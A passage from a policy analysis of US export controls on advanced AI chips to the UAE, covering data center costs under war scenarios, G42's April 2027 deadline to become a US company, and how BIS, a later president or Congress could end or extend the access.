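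| Scenario | Delay | Increase in non-IT construction costs | War insurance per year | Value compared with a US data center |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No war | None | None | None | 3.5% higher |
| Short war | 6 months | 10% | 0.5% of capital spending | 1.7% lower |
| Prolonged war | 1 year | 20% | 1% of capital spending | 7.8% lower |

The construction assumption is the easiest to follow. "Non-IT" costs are those for buildings, power and cooling, without the chips and servers. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, puts the average cost of building a data center at $10.7 million per megawatt. At that price:

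- 100 megawatts × $10.7 million = $1.07 billion
- 10% of $1.07 billion = $107 million

The extra $107 million is about 1% of the data center's $10 billion value. The six-month delay costs more than three times the $107 million, if a delay is as expensive in the UAE as in the United States.

If IT equipment makes up about 70% of capital spending, as in the model, a data center with $1.07 billion in other capital costs would require about $3.6 billion in total. Insurance at 0.5% of that total per year would cost $18 million annually, or slightly more than $200 million over twelve years, before discounting.

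The $18 million may be far too low. If the wartime price of $5 million per $100 million insured buys a year of coverage, insuring the full $3.6 billion would cost about $180 million a year, ten times as much. Prices may have fallen since the spring. A company as rich as Microsoft could also bear much of the risk itself, but it would then have to expect some losses that the model leaves out.

Even before the war, the UAE's lead in speed was mostly a forecast. Phillips-Robins and colleagues based the 22-month figure largely on projections for Stargate UAE, which was still under construction, and they have moderate to low confidence in their estimates for countries other than the United States. GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* noted that nobody had yet built a data center of 100 megawatts or more in the UAE.

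The model is probably a better guide to what American cloud companies will do than to what G42 will do. Amazon can put its next data center in Texas if the UAE looks a few percent less profitable. G42 and the Emirati government want computers in their own country and may accept a lower return to get them. They could also make up the difference by paying more for computing power. In the model, 5% more revenue raises the value of a US data center by about 8.5%, which is more than a UAE data center loses relative to a US one, even in a prolonged war.

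### Reasons to keep building

Soliman (2026), of the Middle East Institute, argued in May that Iran had wanted to make investors hesitate over the Gulf's AI plans and had failed, because the UAE still had the energy, land, capital and political will to build.

Cheap energy gives the UAE only a limited advantage. Electricity costs a US data center less than 5% of its revenue under the model's main assumptions, and GovAI found that total costs in the two countries were similar. The campus would also put a heavy load on the Emirati grid, since at full capacity it could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

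State capital matters more in wartime because a government can finance projects that private lenders and insurers avoid. Air defenses also help, but a data center needs almost perfect protection. Although the UAE intercepted about 94% of Iranian drones in the first days of the war, Amazon still lost an entire availability zone.

Some companies have continued their projects. Microsoft had committed $15.2 billion to AI infrastructure in the UAE, and construction was continuing in the spring, according to Latitude Media. OpenAI told Reuters in September that it was making "good progress". Marc Domenech, a regional vice president at Nvidia, said the war had made countries more eager to have AI systems under their own control, though his company sells the chips for those systems.

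Other investors were more careful. The Next Web reported that Pure Data Center Group paused its investment decisions in the Middle East. G42 itself has hedged by building abroad and has four times as much computing capacity in the United States as in the UAE, according to Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown*.

Sebastian Sons of the German think tank CARPO told DW in June that the UAE would suffer significant damage only if the conflict lasted a long time and the country could not adapt. The ceasefire collapsed two weeks later. There was still no settlement by December, so the prolonged-war scenario is more relevant than when Phillips-Robins and colleagues published their model.

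### Chips and construction since July

It is hard to tell how many chips the UAE has received as a result of the July rule. Approved buyers no longer need licenses, so BIS has no approvals to announce, and the rule does not require buyers to publish what they receive. The rule cannot account for the first batch of chips that the UAE announced in May, since that batch arrived two months before it.

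Leber and colleagues wrote in July that satellite images showed construction of Stargate UAE moving forward despite the fighting. In late October the first 200 megawatts were still due to start operating in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). On November 17 a press release published by IT Business Net, *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026), described them as "supposed to be live this year", which suggests they had not opened by then. The UAE Embassy's target of 500 megawatts in 2026 now looks out of reach.

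If the first 200 megawatts open by the end of December, G42 will have taken about 19 months from the announcement of the campus in May 2025. That would be faster than the model's prewar estimate and would suggest that the war has delayed the project less than critics expected.

The UAE may not have needed the July rule to fill this first part with chips. At 35,000 GB300s per 100 megawatts, the first part has room for about 70,000. G42's authorization from November 2025 would cover half of them, and Oracle, a partner in the project, already had a license for an undisclosed number. Until more of the campus is ready, buildings and electricity may limit G42 more than export controls do.

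License-free access should matter more for the remaining 800 megawatts of Stargate UAE, because a long wait for a license can leave a finished building without chips. But Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite a median forecast from the research organization Epoch AI that the whole first phase would not be complete until January 2028. G42's exemption could lapse in April 2027, before the company has anywhere to put most of the chips.

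## G42's promised move to US ownership and how the access could end or spread

BIS gave G42 and Core42 until April 6, 2027, 270 days after the July rule took effect, to become US companies. It did not define what counts as a US company, and no known sale of G42 had taken place by early December. The UAE government and the eight American companies that BIS approved in July face no such deadline.

### The April 2027 deadline

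BIS described the deadline differently in two parts of the same document. It wrote in the introduction to the rule in the Federal Register that the two companies will have to apply to keep their approved status if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by April 6. This implies that an American G42 could keep its status without applying. But under the note in Supplement No. 8, which does not mention US companies, the approval expires automatically on April 6 unless BIS gives notice otherwise.

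The note is part of the regulations, while the introduction only explains them, so an exporter would be safer following the note. American investors could buy G42 in March, and the company could still lose its exemption in April if BIS had not acted. BIS could also extend G42's approval while the company was still mostly Emirati-owned. The decision therefore depends more on BIS than the introduction suggests.

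If G42 has to apply, it will use the same procedure as any other company in the UAE. An answer can take 35 days, so G42 would need to apply by about March 2 to be sure of hearing by April 6. Even that might be too late to avoid a gap, because after a favorable decision BIS only has to "initiate the process" of adding the company to the list.

If the approval lapsed, BIS would expect exporters to get licenses again for new chips going to G42 in the UAE. G42 could keep the chips it already had, since the rule does not require it to return them or switch them off. This gives the company a reason to import as many as it can before April, though it has few finished buildings to put them in. The UAE government could not easily solve this by buying chips for G42 to run, because BIS excluded contractors from the government's approval.

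The deadline applies only to chips in the UAE. G42 recently announced data centers in France and Italy and set up a European business, according to Al Bayan's *«جي 42» تدرس جمع مليارات الدولارات* (2026). Both countries are in Country Group A:5, where BIS enforces its chip license requirement only against companies from China and other embargoed places. G42 should therefore be able to equip its European sites without a license, whatever happens in April.

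### What "US company" could mean

Morgan Lewis points out that BIS did not define the phrase. It could refer to a company's place of incorporation, headquarters, ownership or control, and the effect on US oversight would differ greatly depending on which is meant.

Incorporation would be the easiest test to meet. Under the Export Control Reform Act, which gives BIS its powers, a company organized under American law is a "United States person". G42 could set up a holding company in Delaware and put its business underneath. American authorities could more easily demand records from such a company or take it to court, but the same people would own and run it. Aryam Investment 1, the vehicle for Sheikh Tahnoon's stake in World Liberty Financial, also had a Delaware entity, but the investment was still Emirati.

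BIS already uses headquarters as a test for Chinese companies, and it describes the American companies in Supplement No. 8 as "U.S.-headquartered". Moving G42's head office would bring some senior managers and documents within reach of American investigators. The engineers who run the computers would still be in Abu Dhabi, and G42's owners would not have to transfer any shares.

Emirati officials reportedly promised that G42 would be "mostly owned by U.S. investors", according to Leber and colleagues, who think this would give the US government greater oversight. Owners with most of the votes can usually choose the board, and American owners would risk prosecution at home if they helped the company break export law. But some shares carry more votes than others, and the chairman could stay in charge if the majority stake were divided among a dozen funds. An American fund may also be investing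 Emirati money, so BIS would have to find out who the fund's investors were.

Control is the most demanding test, because it depends on who appoints the managers, decides which customers get computing power and can order an audit. G42 is far from passing it, judging by the board members named in the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs G42 Board of Directors meeting*. American investors have two of the seven seats, held by Brad Smith of Microsoft and Egon Durban of the private equity firm Silver Lake. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs the board, and the other four members are two senior Abu Dhabi officials and G42's chief executive and general counsel.

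Moving G42 to American control would do the most to address the allegation that it once passed technology to Huawei, because owners with real control could replace any leaders who helped a Chinese company. But the data centers would still be in the UAE, where the government would police the sites and would probably be one of the largest customers, as it could be for Microsoft's data centers there.

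American ownership could also give Washington more information about G42 but less leverage over it. BIS can now make the next extension depend on G42's good behavior. If it listed an American G42 alongside Amazon and Microsoft, the approval would have no expiry date and would cover G42's subsidiaries, and G42 could use STA. BIS would do better to require regular reports on who uses the chips before it gave up the expiry date.

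### The talks with American investors

Reports differ on how much of G42 the planned sale would cover. On July 15, Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that the company was considering selling "some" of its shares to American investors. That is much less than the promise Leber and colleagues describe. Al Bayan belongs to Dubai's state-owned media group, which may have preferred the milder wording.

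On September 3 the newspaper cited a Bloomberg report that G42 was in exploratory talks to raise billions of dollars. The next day Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. According to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*, Bloomberg's unnamed sources mentioned two options, an American majority shareholder or a new entity in the United States. The sources said G42 had made no final decision. G42 replied that it was focused on long-term growth and did not comment on confidential discussions.

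A US majority shareholder would make G42 American-owned, and perhaps American-controlled. A new entity might be American only by registration, depending on who owned it. It might also need its own listing in Supplement No. 8, because BIS approved G42 and Core42 by name.

Raising billions of dollars would not necessarily make G42 mostly American either. Suppose a company is worth $20 billion and Americans already own 10% of it, or $2 billion:

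- If Americans buy existing shares, they need another $8 billion worth to own half of the company.
- If the company issues new shares to raise money, Americans have to buy $16 billion worth, because each new share also makes the company larger. They would then own $18 billion of a company worth $36 billion.

A sale of existing shares would be cheaper for the buyers, but the money would go to the current owners instead of paying for data centers. The owners would also have to give up their majority, which they wouldn't need to do just to raise capital.

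Microsoft and Silver Lake are the obvious candidates to buy more of G42, since both already own shares. Microsoft would reassure BIS more because it runs data centers in the UAE and has a security agreement with G42. A financial investor might simply collect its share of the profits and leave management alone. Any buyer will want assurance that chips will keep arriving after April, but BIS has good reason to promise nothing until the sale is done.

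No American company owns a right to export, so US ownership would not give G42 one. Amazon's and Microsoft's approvals have no expiry date, but BIS can still change them. TNW therefore overstates what G42 would gain when it argues that ownership is the only arrangement G42 would not have to renew, and that it "converts a licence into a property right".

Four months is a short time to sell most of a company chaired by its country's national security adviser. Unless the talks are much further along than Bloomberg reported, BIS will probably have to extend the deadline or judge an incomplete deal.

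### How BIS or a later president could end the access

BIS could remove a company from Supplement No. 8 well before April. The rule contains a procedure for adding companies but none for removing them, and it does not list the breaches that would lead to removal. BIS could make the change without notice, as it did with the July rule.

BIS also has milder options. It could keep G42 on the list but require the company to report where its chips are, or limit how many it receives. Putting the UAE back in Country Group D:4 would be harsher, because it would also take away license exceptions for drones and other military goods. BIS has already threatened to lower the status of countries that tolerate evasion of its November rule on data centers, so it evidently considers the UAE's new status revocable.

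A new president could reverse the policy after January 2029. Leber and colleagues think the decision may be vulnerable if leadership in Washington changes or relationships in the region shift, partly because the United States asked for so little in return. Such reversals can happen fast. The Trump administration stopped enforcing the Biden administration's Diffusion Rule four months after BIS issued it.

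By 2029, however, G42 and the American cloud companies may have filled much of the first phase of the campus with chips. A reversal would cut off new chips without removing those already in place. G42 would still fall behind without replacements, because AI chips become outdated quickly. American companies with billions of dollars invested in the UAE would lobby against a reversal, and a new administration might find it easier to add conditions than to end the access.

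### What Congress could do

Congress can cancel an agency's rule under the Congressional Review Act of 1996. Agencies have to send new rules to both chambers, which then have 60 days to use special procedures to disapprove them, according to a Government Accountability Office (GAO) decision reprinted in the Congressional Record (2026). The law firm Pillsbury notes that a resolution of disapproval needs the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

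The GAO decided in May 2026 that the act also covers BIS's announcement that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. This matters for the UAE because in July BIS similarly chose not to enforce the license requirement for the strongest chips against approved buyers. BIS could not easily argue that Congress has no power over that choice.

The main obstacle to Congress overturning the rule is a presidential veto. President Trump would be very unlikely to sign a repeal of his own administration's policy, and overriding his veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. The Congressional Review Act gives a new Congress another chance to review rules submitted late in the previous session, but it is uncertain whether a rule from July came late enough.

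U.S. Senate's *S.Res. 598* (2026), a pending resolution introduced on February 5, condemns Trump's decision to let the UAE have advanced chips, calls for its reversal and cites the World Liberty deal. It would not change the law even if it passed, because it only states the Senate's opinion. It predates both the war and the July rule, so it targets the earlier approvals.

The bills with the best chance of becoming law target China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved several export control bills in April with support from both parties, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House* (2026). By mid-July senators had put three chip bills into a package of amendments to the annual defense bill, despite opposition from the tech industry, according to the Office of Senator Banks (2026). At the time, Democrats were blocking debate on the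 defense bill, partly because they opposed the Iran war.

*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported on December 4, citing Bloomberg, that Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had agreed to attach the three bills to the final defense bill. His was the last approval the bills' supporters needed. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.

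The main bill of the three would not end the UAE's access, at least as senators introduced it in April. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) requires licenses for chips going to "countries of concern" (China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia) or to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent there. The secretary of state could add other countries, but only those that were in country group D:5 on January 1, 2026, which did not include the UAE. The bill would therefore cover a Chinese company's data center in Abu Dhabi but not G42's.

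The bill also defines "allied countries" as those that were in Country Group A on January 1, 2026, six months before BIS added the UAE. The senators chose that date before the UAE was added, so they may not have been trying to exclude it. The definition could deny the UAE benefits that Congress later gives to allies, but it would not cancel the July exemption.

Representative Brian Mast, a Florida Republican, offered a House version in June that would be more relevant to an American G42. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would exempt "trusted United States persons" from chip license requirements in most of the world, including the UAE, as long as they or their subsidiaries kept ownership and control of the chips. To qualify, a company would need to:

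- keep at least half of its computing power in the United States
- meet security standards and check its customers
- limit ownership by entities from countries of concern to 10%
- undergo an audit or formally attest to its compliance every year

The ownership limit would not exclude G42, because the UAE is not a country of concern. A G42 incorporated in Delaware could apparently meet the limit even if Emiratis owned all of it. The requirement on computing power would be harder to meet as the Abu Dhabi campus grows. Bloomberg Law's *UAE’s AI Leader Anchors New Downtown Minneapolis Data Center* (2026) reports that the space Core42 took in Minneapolis in May is 20 megawatts. That is a tenth of the campus's first stage. The data centers in France and Italy would also count as computing power abroad.

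Mast's amendment is still useful as a model for BIS. It resolves much of the question BIS left open in July by setting conditions on security, customers and audits, none of which the word "American" guarantees by itself.

The Congress elected in November 2026 will meet in January, three months before G42's deadline. Leber and colleagues expected scrutiny of the chip sales to intensify if control of Congress changed. A Democratic majority in either chamber could hold hearings and demand BIS's internal advice without Republican help. It could not reverse the rule alone, but BIS would find it more awkward to extend G42's approval without an ownership change if officials had to defend that decision under oath.

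### Whether other countries could get the same terms

No other state in the Middle East is known to have received the UAE's terms since July. Leber and colleagues wrote that Israel, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states would "no doubt" seek a similar arrangement, and doubted that the United States could keep favoring the UAE over its neighbors. Morgan Lewis expects the rule to become the template if Washington considers other partners. But neither Israel nor Saudi Arabia is publicly known to have asked for the same terms or received an answer.

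Saudi Arabia would gain the most. Its state-backed AI company, Humain, has announced plans for 600,000 chips over three years, but the license it received in November 2025 covers only up to 35,000, or about 6%. Humain received at least some of its Blackwell chips in December 2025, months before the UAE announced its first batch. But Humain may not need the rest soon. Leber and colleagues say its executives offer few specifics about what they would build, and they see signs that demand in the region for the best chips is weakening.

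Israel has less reason to ask, because ordinary Israeli buyers can already get AI chips without a license. Moving up to A:5 would mainly give Israeli companies wider use of STA for sensitive equipment. If BIS imposed the UAE's whole arrangement on Israel, including its list of approved chip buyers, most Israeli companies would be worse off.

If these governments do ask, they will want to know whether they can offer help in a war in exchange for chips. BIS did not specify what kind of help in Operation Epic Fury had counted, or how much. So far, such help has been neither enough nor necessary for an upgrade. Israel fought far more than the UAE and got no upgrade, while India joined A:5 in 2018 without fighting alongside the United States.

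If BIS had meant to reward Gulf states for fighting, Bahrain and Kuwait would be the natural next candidates. Both reportedly bombed Iran in July, and they are better test cases than Israel because they have more to gain from a higher export status. Neither is known to have received that status, though they may not have asked for it, and neither has an AI company on the scale of G42.

The UAE also had advantages that its neighbors would struggle to copy. It was the largest US trading partner in the Middle East and a major investor in the United States. In 2024 it became a Major Defense Partner, a status that only India then held, according to Morgan Lewis. Both countries later moved to A:5. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but they give another government that wants A:5 status more reason to seek Major Defense Partner status than to join a war.

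The UAE's wartime help therefore looks more like a reason to widen its own access than a standard for other countries. That is probably for the best, because a policy of giving chips to states that fight would disadvantage Qatar and Oman, whose value to Washington during this war was their ability to talk to Iran.

The demand for American ownership would be easier to repeat, since Washington can impose it on any company in peacetime. TNW suggests that other countries' leading AI companies may face the same choice as G42. Saudi Arabia would then have to decide whether unlimited chips were worth giving Americans a majority stake in Humain. If BIS extends G42's approval in April without a sale, the Saudis will have a strong argument for refusing.
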